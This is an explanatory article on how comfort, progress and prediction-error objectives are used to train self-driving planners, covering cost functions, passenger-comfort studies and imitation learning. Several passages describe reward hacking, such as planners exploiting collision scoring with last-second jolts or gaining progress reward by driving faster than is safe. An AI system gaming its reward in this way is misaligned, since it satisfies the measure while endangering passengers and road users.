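# Comfort, progress and prediction accuracy as training objectives for self-driving models, and where they part from safe driving

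## How a drive is turned into a number

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that takes in sensor data, the route and the car's speed, and outputs a trajectory, which is the series of positions and speeds the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Engineers used to write planners by hand, but most planners in current research are neural networks that learn to drive through training. Training needs a single number that improves when the driving improves.

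Researchers score a drive by measuring how hard the car corners and brakes, how far and how fast it travels, and how closely its plan matches what a human driver did in the same place. Safety is much harder to measure, and a planner can become more dangerous by improving on any of these measures.

### From sensors to a score

Early driving networks output steering and throttle commands directly. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from commands to trajectories, which a program can check for collisions, comfort and road departures before the car moves. A separate controller then follows the trajectory. In the *NAVSIM* benchmark (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), the planner commits to four seconds of future poses (positions and headings), and a controller computes steering and acceleration ten times a second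 to follow them.

A loss or a cost is a number that training or planning pushes down; a reward is one that it pushes up. The difference is mostly vocabulary. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, line up the terms of several fields and note that a motion planner's cost is a reward multiplied by −1. The rewards for the single steps of a drive add up to its return G, and training looks for the planner with the highest expected return J:

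$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$$

Here τ is one drive, s is the situation at a given step, a is the car's action and π is the planner. J ranks every possible planner from worst to best. A mistake in R therefore affects how the car drives, and a better training method only makes the car follow the mistake more closely.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways a number can change a planner's behaviour. In imitation learning, the program compares the planner's output with the human driver's in each recorded scene and adjusts the network to reduce the average mismatch. In reinforcement learning, the planner tries out several trajectories, the reward function scores each, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely next time. If all of them score the same, the network learns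 almost nothing from the update. In search at driving time, the program draws a set of candidate trajectories from the network, scores them and drives the best one. This does not change the network, so the program can never pick a manoeuvre that the network did not propose.

### Four things to measure

Lateral acceleration is the sideways acceleration in a bend, which passengers feel as a push towards the outside. It equals speed squared divided by the radius of the bend:

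$$a_{\text{lat}}=\frac{v^2}{r}$$

On a bend with a radius of 50 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) has a lateral acceleration of 10²/50 = 2.0 m/s². At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a 50% increase in speed, the lateral acceleration more than doubles to 15²/50 = 4.5 m/s².

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, $j=\Delta a/\Delta t$, and passengers feel it as a jolt. A car entering a bend from a straight builds up lateral acceleration from zero. Suppose the road tightens into the 50 m bend over 10 m. At 10 m/s the car covers those 10 m in one second, so the average jerk is 2.0 m/s³. At 15 m/s it takes two thirds of a second, and the average jerk rises to 6.75 m/s³.

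Progress is distance travelled along the intended route. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical version. It projects the car's position onto the centreline of the lane, rewards the distance gained since the last step, and adds a reward for speed, v/v_max, with v_max at 80 km/h. The car receives neither reward if it is heading the wrong way. That condition matters because a reward for distance or speed alone also rewards a car for driving away from its destination, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. In the bend, a four-second plan makes 40 m of progress at the lower speed and 60 m at the higher.

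Displacement error is the distance between where the planner would put the car and where the human driver actually was. Papers call the straight-line distance at a given moment L2. Its average over the plan is the ADE (average displacement error), and its value at the end is the FDE (final displacement error):

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert_2, \qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert_2$$

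where $\hat p_t$ is the planned position and $p_t$ the recorded one. To turn the error into a reward, *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) uses exp(−FDE/s), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards zero at a rate that the constant s sets.

Suppose the human driver took the bend at 10 m/s and the planner proposes 15 m/s on the same line. The two positions are 5 m apart after one second and about 20 m apart after four. Sampled once a second, the ADE is roughly 12 m. A plan to take the bend at 5 m/s has exactly the same errors, but behind the human driver instead of ahead. ADE measures how far a plan departs from the recording, not whether the departure is dangerous. Guan and colleagues also note that a recorded trajectory is what one driver did on one occasion, and that other trajectories may have been just as good.

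### Weights are exchange rates

The usual way to get one number out of several is a weighted sum:

$$R=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n$$

*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) uses a representative reward. It adds points for speed towards the goal, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of any intrusion into the safe margin around other road users, small penalties for jerk and lateral acceleration, a penalty for straying from the path, and a large penalty for moving near the stop line at a red light.

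These terms have different units, so each weight sets how much of one is traded for another. On the earlier bend, a plan could be scored by its metres of progress minus w times the squared lateral acceleration, summed over each second. Over four seconds, the plan at 10 m/s scores 40 − 16w and the plan at 15 m/s scores 60 − 81w, so the faster plan wins whenever w is below about 0.31. If the planner can choose any speed, the best one is $(625/w)^{1/3}$ m/s. That is 8.5 m/s with w = 1, and 18.4 m/s with w = 0.1, at a lateral acceleration of 6.8 m/s². By choosing w, the designer has therefore chosen a cornering speed, perhaps without noticing, and neither term accounts for the wet leaves on the road or the cyclist just beyond the bend.

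Leaving the weights out does not help. Most of the reward functions that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed just add their terms, which amounts to setting every weight to one, so the choice of units determines how much each term counts. Some designers first divide each quantity by its maximum. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) does this with acceleration, steering rate and jerk, and sets the maximum jerk to the maximum acceleration divided by the simulation's time step. The time step therefore affects how comfort is scored. With a step of 0.1 s, 1 m/s² of acceleration is penalised as much as 10 m/s³ of jerk. With a step of 0.05 s, it is penalised as much as 20 m/s³.

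It is less clear how much the exact weights matter in practice. *Driving is a Game* (2025) weights progress at 0.9 and comfort at 0.15, so one unit of its progress term offsets six of its comfort term. It reports that other combinations changed performance on a hard set of test scenes only slightly. Removing a term altogether noticeably hurt performance, and removing progress hurt it most. These results give some reassurance that the weights don't need precise tuning, but they don't cover terms that nobody thought to include.

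### Penalty, threshold, gate, constraint

The same quantity can count toward the number in different ways, and the form of its term often matters more than its weight. The table below uses the 50 m bend again, with a lateral-acceleration limit of 4.89 m/s² in the last three rows.

| Form | 10 m/s (2.0 m/s²) | 15 m/s (4.5 m/s²) | 16 m/s (5.1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth penalty, −a² | −4.0 | −20.3 | −26.2 |
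| Threshold | comfort score 1 | comfort score 1 | comfort score 0 |
| Gate | total × 1 | total × 1 | total × 0 |
| Hard constraint | available | available | not available |

A smooth penalty grows with every increase in the penalized quantity. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, subtracts the square of the jerk from the reward in its comfort mode, so doubling the jerk quadruples the penalty.

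A threshold only separates pass from fail. The limit in the table comes from *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose comfort check also caps forward jerk at 4.13 m/s³. Under the lateral limit alone, every speed up to 15.6 m/s in this bend gets the same comfort score. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that the slope of the score is zero inside the passing range, so changes there don't affect it. They found an example when they tested the planner Plan-R1 in the nuPlan simulator. After reinforcement learning, its peak forward jerk rose by 0.136 m/s³ on average in replayed traffic, while the pass/fail comfort term showed no reliable change. The rise is small, but a larger one that stayed below the limit would not have changed the comfort term either.

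A gate multiplies the rest of the score, so failing it reduces the total or sets it to zero. PDMS, NAVSIM's composite score, treats collisions this way. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) goes further and sets the return for a whole 3.2-second stretch to −5 if the car collides, or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, at any point in it. Otherwise, the return is the car's progress multiplied by factors that include lane position, speed and comfort. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, so a rough ride can at most halve the reward for progress.

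*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) treats comfort as a hard constraint. Every tenth of a second, the system calculates which accelerations and steering rates would keep the car within a set of comfort limits, and the planner can choose only among those. A limit on hard braking therefore applies even when the car needs to brake hard for a child. In simulation, collisions rose as the limits tightened: 0.48% of cars collided without limits, 1.65% with limits at the extremes of human driving, and 2.27% with limits at ordinary passenger comfort. The first increase is partly an artefact, since the unconstrained cars avoided collisions with last-second jolts that no human driver would produce. The second is harder to dismiss, because both sets of limits lie within the range of human driving and the other two constrained designs in the experiment showed the same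 rise.

### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop evaluation scores the trajectory a planner produces for a recorded scene. The plan has no effect on the planner's next input. In closed-loop evaluation, the car drives in simulation or on a road, and each action changes the next input. NAVSIM falls between the two. It simulates the car following its four-second plan, but the planner receives no new input along the way and the other traffic does not react.

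The distinction matters because errors compound. A planner trained on recordings of human driving has learned from the situations that human drivers get into. If it drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane, few recordings start from there, so its next plan is likely to be slightly worse and take the car further out. *LaWanle* (2026) treats this as an established property of planners cloned from human driving. An open-loop test cannot detect this compounding because every scene starts from where the human driver was.

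Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the L2 errors of seven planners with their closed-loop driving scores and found no significant correlation (Spearman's ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, the planner with the smallest error, UniAD at 0.73 m, had the second-lowest driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had the highest score with an error of 0.92 m. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports, for one planner in one simulator, that plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in runs that the car completed (2.0 m).

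### Why not just measure safety?

Many reward functions address this by penalizing crashes. The simplest crash term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. But crashes are rare. Yang and colleagues note that failures seldom appear in recordings of expert drivers and that a planner exploring at random has trouble reaching them. In NAVSIM's test set of about 12,000 scenes, human drivers score 100% for avoiding at-fault collisions, after the benchmark's makers filtered out scenes in which the human trajectory scored badly. A planner that imitates such data has no crashes to learn from.

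Near misses would be more plentiful than collisions, but these training signals don't distinguish them from safe driving. A collision-only penalty is zero whether a car leaves a cyclist ten centimetres or a metre and a half, a flaw that Abouelazm and colleagues point out. Imitation is worse in this respect because a recorded near miss is treated like any other human driving, and the loss falls when the planner copies it.

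Designers therefore add proxy measures of danger. The most common is time-to-collision, the time until contact if all road users keep their current speed and direction. A 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives a time-to-collision of four seconds. A reward function can penalize values below a chosen threshold. This detects a car that follows too closely but misses a pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step out, because there would be no collision if the pedestrian kept standing there.

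A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as a simpler specification that reflects an intended objective nobody can observe directly. Every quantity in this section's formulas is a proxy for good driving rather than a direct measure of safety.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. Zhu and colleagues apply this to driving scores, arguing that a score which ranks existing planners correctly may fail on planners trained to raise it, because training changes the trajectories being scored.

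In a single system, this is called reward hacking, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. The last-second jolts in the experiment by Rothenhäusler and colleagues are an example. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates a formal test from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true objective. Progress fails this test in the 50 m bend, where a planner can always score higher by driving faster until the tyres lose grip.

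## Hand-written cost functions and the science of passenger comfort

From about 2005 to 2018, the usual planner was a search program. Engineers wrote a cost function by hand, and the program searched several times a second for the trajectory with the lowest cost. Such a planner does not learn from data, so its behaviour follows from the cost terms, their weights and the limits on the search.

Many of those terms measured comfort. *Trajectory planning for Bertha* (Ziegler, Bender and colleagues, 2014) describes the planner of a car that autonomously drove the 103 km Bertha Benz Memorial Route in Germany. The planner's objective function expresses comfort and the car's physical limits, while obstacles enter as constraints. The constraints ruled out unsafe trajectories, and comfort helped determine which of the remaining ones the planner chose.

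### Jerk, time and lane position

A car that has just swerved around a parked van has to get back to the middle of its lane. Werling, Kammel and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame*, score the return with three terms:

$$C_{\text{lat}}=k_j\int \dddot d(t)^2\,dt+k_tT+k_d\,d_1^2$$

Here d is the car's distance from the lane centre, T is the duration of the manoeuvre and d₁ is the offset at the end. The first term adds up squared sideways jerk. It is lowest if the car never returns to the centre, since a car that stays parallel to its lane has no sideways jerk. The other two terms penalise a slow or incomplete return.

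The weights on jerk ($k_j$) and duration ($k_t$) determine how briskly the car moves. For a sideways shift of 3.5 m, about one lane width, the smoothest motion lasting T seconds has a total squared jerk of 720 × 3.5²/T⁵, so the duration that minimizes the cost function is $(3600\times 3.5^2\,k_j/k_t)^{1/6}$. With equal weights, the shift takes 5.9 s and lateral acceleration peaks at 0.57 m/s². Reducing the jerk weight to a tenth shortens the shift to about 4 s and raises the peak to 1.2 m/s².

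A matching cost for speed along the road combines forward jerk, time and the squared difference between final and desired speed. When the car follows another vehicle, the last term instead measures the distance from a target point a set time gap behind that vehicle. The total cost is $k_{\text{lat}}C_{\text{lat}}+k_{\text{lon}}C_{\text{lon}}$.

The cost function has no term for collisions. The program generates a large set of candidate trajectories, discards those that accelerate too hard, turn too tightly or touch another road user's predicted position, and follows the lowest-cost trajectory that remains. Werling and colleagues rejected a penalty for coming close to obstacles because such penalties are hard to tune and make the car unpredictable. Instead, they enlarged the car's outline by a safety margin that grows slightly towards the end of the plan. Passing just outside that margin therefore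 adds no more to a trajectory's cost than leaving a whole lane free.

Their highway simulation shows how the remaining weights can change the car's driving. The car's desired speed was 5 m/s above the traffic's. With about equal weights on sideways and forward costs, it followed the vehicle ahead. With a much lower sideways weight, it overtook, and for about 20 seconds it drove in a way the paper calls reckless. The collision check was the same in both cases. The researchers held off testing this on a real road because of the risk.

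### Apollo's planner

Baidu's open-source Apollo platform used a more elaborate cost. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, choose a path first, then a speed along it, and repeat the two steps as each affects the other. The path cost penalizes heading away from the lane direction, curvature, changes in curvature, distance from the lane centre and closeness to obstacles. The speed cost is

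$$C=w_1\int g(v-v_{\text{ref}})\,dt+w_2\int a^2\,dt+w_3\int j^2\,dt+w_4C_{\text{obs}}$$

where a is forward acceleration, j is forward jerk and v_ref is a reference speed that depends on the speed limit, the road's curvature and other traffic rules. The function g can penalize driving too fast differently from driving too slowly.

In this design, a near miss does cost something. The path's obstacle term depends on the distance d between the car and the obstacle:

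$$C_{\text{obs}}(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d>d_n\\ C_{\text{nudge}}(d-d_c) & d_c\le d\le d_n\\ C_{\text{collision}} & d<d_c\end{cases}$$

An obstacle farther away than d_n adds no cost. Within that distance, the cost rises as the gap shrinks, and it jumps to a very large value below the safety buffer d_c. A second stage then smooths the rough plan. Its cost function has terms for smoothness and for staying near the rough plan, but none for obstacles, and it keeps position, speed, acceleration and jerk within hard limits.

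Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their planner has to trade safety against what they call "passability". A rule that abandons a lane change whenever there is a vehicle behind is safe, but in heavy traffic the car may never change lanes. By May 2018 the planner had driven about 68,000 km on roads in several kinds of traffic. That distance is good evidence that it could cope with ordinary driving, but is far too short to estimate how often it would have a fatal crash.

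### The price of a fast bend

In the earlier bend example, the comfort weight set the cornering speed. The result is simpler if the planner pays for time instead of earning points for distance. Take a bend of length L and radius r, and charge the car w_t for every second it spends there, plus w_c times its squared lateral acceleration for each of those seconds. At constant speed v, the bend takes L/v seconds, so the total cost is

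$$C=\frac{L}{v}\left(w_t+w_c\frac{v^4}{r^2}\right)=L\left(\frac{w_t}{v}+\frac{w_cv^3}{r^2}\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives $v^4=w_tr^2/(3w_c)$. Since lateral acceleration is v²/r, the cheapest plan has

$$a_{\text{lat}}=\sqrt{\frac{w_t}{3w_c}}$$

The resulting lateral acceleration does not depend on the bend's radius. A ratio w_t/w_c of 12 gives 2 m/s², and a ratio of 48 gives 4 m/s². On a bend of 50 m radius, these accelerations correspond to speeds of 10 m/s and 14.1 m/s.

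This result doesn't account for sight distance or grip. Suppose a hedge hides everything more than 25 m ahead, and the car needs half a second to react before it brakes at 5 m/s². It stops in 15 m from 10 m/s but needs 27 m from 14.1 m/s, so at the higher speed it would hit a stationary car just out of sight. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can supply only about 2.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so a car whose planned path requires 4 m/s² would slide off the road.

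Apollo's reference speed can handle part of this, because it accounts for curvature before the optimisation starts. Engineers could also lower it for hedges and snow, but they would have to write those rules themselves, because no choice of comfort weight can replace them.

### How much acceleration passengers accept

An engineer needs a target acceleration to set the weights, and published targets differ. A 1976 survey of public transport put acceptable forward acceleration at about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s². ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control, allows braking of up to 3.5 or 5 m/s², depending on speed. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) note in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* that ISO 22179 gives no empirical grounds for those values.

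They ran their own experiment with 23 people, who sat one at a time in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. Participants kept their eyes closed and felt 136 pulses of motion forwards, backwards and to either side. They rated the discomfort of each pulse with a number and later matched their numbers to seven labels. The table gives the highest peak acceleration, in m/s², that the fitted model assigns to each label. Anything above the last row is "Terrible".

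| Rating | Forwards | Backwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

On this scale, even the slower of the two bend plans is "Terrible". A plan would stay within "So-so" only if the ratio w_t/w_c fell to 2.9, at which the car would take the 50 m bend at 7 m/s (25 km/h). The lateral limit of 4.89 m/s² in the pass/fail comfort check described earlier is more than two and a half times the threshold for "Terrible".

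But these thresholds are probably too strict for a real car. When the same researchers recorded ordinary driving in The Hague, the 99th percentile of acceleration was 2.2 m/s², and people don't usually describe one per cent of a normal drive as terrible. The participants couldn't see what was coming, and some said the unpredictability itself was uncomfortable. The platform could also move only half a metre from its centre, so no pulse lasted longer than about 2.5 s, and it couldn't reproduce the steady sideways pull of a long bend.

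Surprisingly, discomfort fell as jerk rose for 12 of the 23 participants. It increased for six, and for the other five the fitted model had no jerk effect. High-jerk pulses were also short, and some participants said afterwards that a jolt was over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did. A squared-jerk penalty is mathematically convenient because it yields smooth polynomial trajectories, but the evidence that it measures what passengers feel is weaker than its popularity suggests.

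Horn and colleagues tested braking on a closed track with 36 passengers in an automated VW Golf. In one profile, deceleration built up steadily to 1.0 m/s². Two others copied a professional chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked. Their peaks were 1.0 and 1.5 m/s². Passengers rated all three profiles as comfortable. The gentler chauffeur profile was most often the favourite, but passengers seemed to prefer the steady one for stop signs. Reading or otherwise looking away from the road made no difference to their comfort. Earlier studies had put the comfortable peak between 0.5 and 1.3 m/s². In one of them, participants preferred firmer braking at 1.35 m/s² to earlier, gentler braking that peaked at 0.81 m/s².

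Researchers agree more that sideways motion is worse for comfort than forward and backward motion. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared passengers' ratings with how the vehicle moved on each stretch of road. They found that lateral and rotational movement had significant effects on comfort, and that forward and backward movement mattered less.

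Engineers can also use ISO 2631-1, the international standard for whole-body vibration. It filters the acceleration to emphasize the frequencies people are sensitive to, then takes the root mean square (RMS), an average that gives more weight to large values. The discomfort ranges deliberately overlap, with 0.5 to 1.0 m/s² classed as "fairly uncomfortable", 0.8 to 1.6 as "uncomfortable" and 1.25 to 2.5 as "very uncomfortable". The standard suits continuous shaking better than single manoeuvres. In the experiment by de Winkel and colleagues, the standard's model explained about 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, compared with 75% for a regression on peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape.

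Motion sickness is a separate problem, because it comes from slow, repeated swaying at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 cycles per second. At the same peak acceleration, a sway at 0.2 cycles per second has a fifth of the jerk of a sway at 1 cycle per second. A squared-jerk penalty is therefore 25 times smaller for the slower sway, even though it is more likely to make people sick. Susceptibility varies a lot. Of Horn's 36 participants, 15 said that reading or using a phone on curved roads made them feel ill within five minutes. According to the review *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles*, the lack of consistent study protocols has held back knowledge in this field.

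A "comfort limit" can mean different things. Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested two sets of limits from Bae and colleagues, who based the tighter set on thresholds for seated occupants and the looser set on observed driving. The looser set describes what drivers do, which is little evidence of whether their passengers enjoyed it. A third, stricter profile is based on standing bus and train passengers losing their balance.

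Passengers' comfort also depends on how risky the drive feels, which an accelerometer can't measure. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 participants continuously rated their comfort during drives designed to feel more or less risky. Comfort fell as perceived risk rose, and it generally recovered once the car had stopped successfully. A car that brakes late but smoothly for a pedestrian could therefore score well on jerk and still frighten its passengers.

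### Early braking and emergency braking

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s when an obstacle appears 25 m ahead. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 15²/(2 × 25) = 4.5 m/s². If a comfort limit caps the planned deceleration at 3 m/s², the car reaches the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 3 × 25) ≈ 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h.

At 3 m/s² the car needs 37.5 m to stop. If it had detected the obstacle 12.5 m sooner, or 0.8 s at that speed, it could have stopped within the limit. Comfort and safety are compatible as long as the car has enough warning. A cost on hard braking then helps because it favours plans that start to slow down early.

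*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vehicle cutting into a self-driving car's lane. The car either reacts once the vehicle has entered the lane or predicts the move and acts early.

| Strategy | Start of braking or lane change before the reactive crash | Peak deceleration | Peak forward jerk | ISO-weighted RMS | Outcome |
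|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| React | 0.97 s | 6.4 m/s² | 11.9 m/s³ | 1.52 m/s² | collision |
| Predict and brake | about 3.5 s | 4.4 m/s² | 4.1 m/s³ | 1.42 m/s² | no collision |
| Predict and change lane | about 3.5 s | 0.6 m/s² | 1.1 m/s³ | 0.53 m/s² | no collision |

All the comfort figures cover the three seconds before the reactive car's crash and exclude the impact. They come from one representative run out of three for each strategy, so they illustrate the differences between strategies but don't establish how large those differences are. Acting early was both safer and smoother. But the car that crashed and the one that braked in time scored almost the same on the ISO measure, so a planner that relied on it would have little basis for choosing to brake in time.

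When the warning comes too late, the form of the comfort term matters. Suppose the cost is w times squared deceleration, summed over time, plus a fixed penalty P for a collision. Steady braking from speed v to a stop at deceleration a adds w × a × v to the cost, which is 67.5w in the example. If the car is going to hit the obstacle anyway, the plan with the lowest cost is not to brake at all, because P is the same at any impact speed. Among steady-braking plans, the planner therefore stops if P is above 67.5w and otherwise drives into the obstacle at 15 m/s. With a penalty that grows with impact speed, which Abouelazm and colleagues found in one of the reward functions they reviewed, braking before an impact at least reduces the penalty.

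A hard limit fails in a different way, by leaving the planner with no valid plan. With a cap of 3 m/s² and no room to steer around the obstacle, every candidate in Werling's method breaks either the acceleration limit or the collision check. Apollo has a separate emergency module for cases in which the normal system can't function. Engineers can make such a module ignore comfort, but they have to decide when it takes over, and a late handover wastes distance the car needs for braking.

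Penalties for hard braking have nevertheless carried over into reinforcement learning. Two of the reward functions reviewed by Abouelazm and colleagues include such a penalty, which they warn may conflict with safety. Nine others leave out comfort, which avoids that conflict but also removes the incentive to brake early and gently.

### Comfort terms in a 2026 training loss

The old cost terms are still used to train neural networks. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train DIVA, which outputs throttle, brake and steering. During training, a model of the vehicle simulates the next two seconds of motion, and the loss compares the result with an expert's recorded driving. Further terms penalize abrupt changes in the commands, forward jerk, lateral acceleration above a comfort limit, and tyre use (the share of the available sideways grip) above another limit.

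The tyre term accounts for friction, which the bend formula left out, and training varies that friction between 40% and 100% of its normal value. On the road, however, the car would have to know how slippery the surface is, and the researchers report as a negative result that DIVA can't estimate friction reliably from the car's speed and rate of turn. The comfort and tyre terms still don't include sight distance, so any caution at a hedge that blocks the view has to come from the expert's example.

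On 220 simulated routes, DIVA roughly halved mean jerk, from 16.7 to 8.9 m/s³, compared with the same planner paired with a conventional controller. The driving score rose from 83.8 to 86.7, and the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios rose from 78% to 90%. It is unclear how much the comfort terms contributed to these gains, because none of the comparison runs removed them. Smoothness alone was not enough for a high driving score, since another controller in the experiment had the best comfort score but the lowest driving score, 79.6.

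When the situation calls for braking, DIVA's loss also penalizes being ahead of the expert, or faster, four times as heavily as being behind or slower. This makes the car commit to stopping once the estimated probability that it should stop exceeds 20%. Without the heavier penalty, the driving score on a harder set of 52 routes was 4.3 points lower, but the uncertainty is wide enough that there may be no effect.

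## Imitating human drivers: prediction error as the objective, 2016 to 2024

Human drivers slow down for packed snow or for a hedge that hides the road, and a model trained to imitate them can learn to do the same without a separate penalty term for grip or sight distance. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the network sees one recorded moment at a time and learns to output the driver's action or path.

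Imitation learning for driving is older than most hand-written planners. In 1989, a small network called ALVINN learned to follow a road from camera and laser data. Interest revived in 2016, when researchers at NVIDIA trained a much deeper network to steer a car from camera images. By 2023, most learned planners were trained to predict where the human driver would go.

### How behaviour cloning works

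A training example has three parts: what the sensors recorded (o), a navigation command such as "turn left" (c), and what the driver did (a). The command is there because a picture of a junction doesn't show which way the driver meant to go. Training looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest total loss ℓ over all examples:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i,c_i,\theta),a_i\big), \qquad \ell=\lVert F(o_i,c_i,\theta)-a_i\rVert^2$$

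Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used this loss for steering in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. In each training step, the network F outputs steering angles for 120 recorded images, and the program squares each difference from the recorded angle and changes θ slightly to reduce the average. They repeated this step up to 500,000 times. Because of the squaring, one error of 10° adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 1°.

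The London company Wayve applied the method to speed as well as steering. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, trained a network that outputs a current value y and a slope m for each. The loss compares that straight line with what the driver did over the next N steps:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{\Delta_n}\left(y_t+m_t\Delta_n-a_{t+n}\right)^2$$

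Here Δₙ is the time ahead and γ is a discount factor for later moments. Planners that output a trajectory use displacement error for the same purpose.

### The case for copying people

None of these formulas has a weight for comfort, progress or safety. In a hand-written cost function, one comfort weight set the cornering acceleration for every bend, regardless of what was around the corner. A recording of human driving contains a different trade-off for each situation. The same driver may take an open bend at 10 m/s and a blind one at 7 m/s, and a network that reproduces both speeds has learned to take blind bends more slowly without an engineer writing that rule.

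Prediction error also penalizes plans that are faster than the human driver's, which progress rewards can favor. If the network matched the human in every situation, it would be exactly as safe as the human.

Another argument for imitation is that it reduces engineering work. Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Urban Driver* that hand-written cost functions scale poorly as driving gets more complex and rare events accumulate, whereas imitation can improve with more data. This data is fairly easy to collect. Hawke and colleagues trained networks on 30 hours of driving by people who chose their own routes and had no special instructions. The networks drove about 35 km on public roads in a European city, at best going nearly 2 km without the safety driver intervening. This was a lot to achieve with 30 hours of data, but the three main versions averaged one intervention every 222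 to 306 m, which is far from safe driving.

Some weighting remained, though. Most recorded driving is nearly straight, so a plain average of prediction error reflects errors on turns very little. Codevilla et al. and Hawke et al. both sampled their data to give turns more influence. Showing the network a kind of scene more often gives errors there more weight in training.

The larger difficulty is that real networks never reach zero error, and the loss doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

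### ChauffeurNet: imitation was not enough

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo's Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested the method with far more data, about 60 days of continuous expert driving. Their network's input is a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights, the route and the surrounding vehicles, not camera images. It outputs ten positions over the next two seconds.

The imitation loss is the sum of five terms. Two compare the car's predicted position and outline with the recorded ones, and the other three penalise errors in heading, speed and exact position within a 20 cm grid cell. A car driven by a model trained on this loss alone got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street or drove into it.

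Bansal and colleagues then made several changes. They shifted the car's recorded position by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60°, and computed a smooth path back to the human's route. These synthetic examples teach recovery from drift, and the researchers deliberately kept some in which the car hits something or leaves the road. They also added what they call environment losses, including one for collisions:

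$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

B is the predicted probability that the car covers a given pixel at step k, Obj is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere, and W and H are the image's width and height. The off-road loss has the same form but replaces Obj with a mask that is 1 off the road and 0 on it. A third loss penalises leaving the recorded path, regardless of speed. The collision loss depends on the synthetic examples because real recordings contain no crashes. Once the network predicts roughly what the human did in those recordings, the overlap is close to zero and the network has nothing left to learn from this loss.

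The last change was imitation dropout. For a random half of the training examples, the program switched the imitation loss off, leaving only the environment losses. The researchers compared five models, each in 20 variations of a scenario:

| Model | Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a shifted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | imitation only | collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | never recovers |
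| M1 | M0 plus shifted examples | collides about half the time | recovers at lower speeds |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | collides about half the time | recovers at lower speeds |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | collides about half the time | always recovers |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | collides 10% of the time | always recovers |

Adding a collision loss did little to help the model get past the parked car, whether imitation kept its full weight or half of it. Only imitation dropout helped much, but M4, the model trained with it, did worse than M3 when it came up behind a much slower car. M4 twice tried to go around the car too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. With 20 runs per scenario, small differences mean little, but the gap between 10% and about half is unlikely to be due to chance.

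The researchers also measured prediction error on 10,000 recorded examples. M0 had a lower error than M4, so anyone choosing between them by prediction error would have picked M0, the model that could not get back to the middle of its lane.

M4 went on to drive a real car, although Bansal and colleagues judged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

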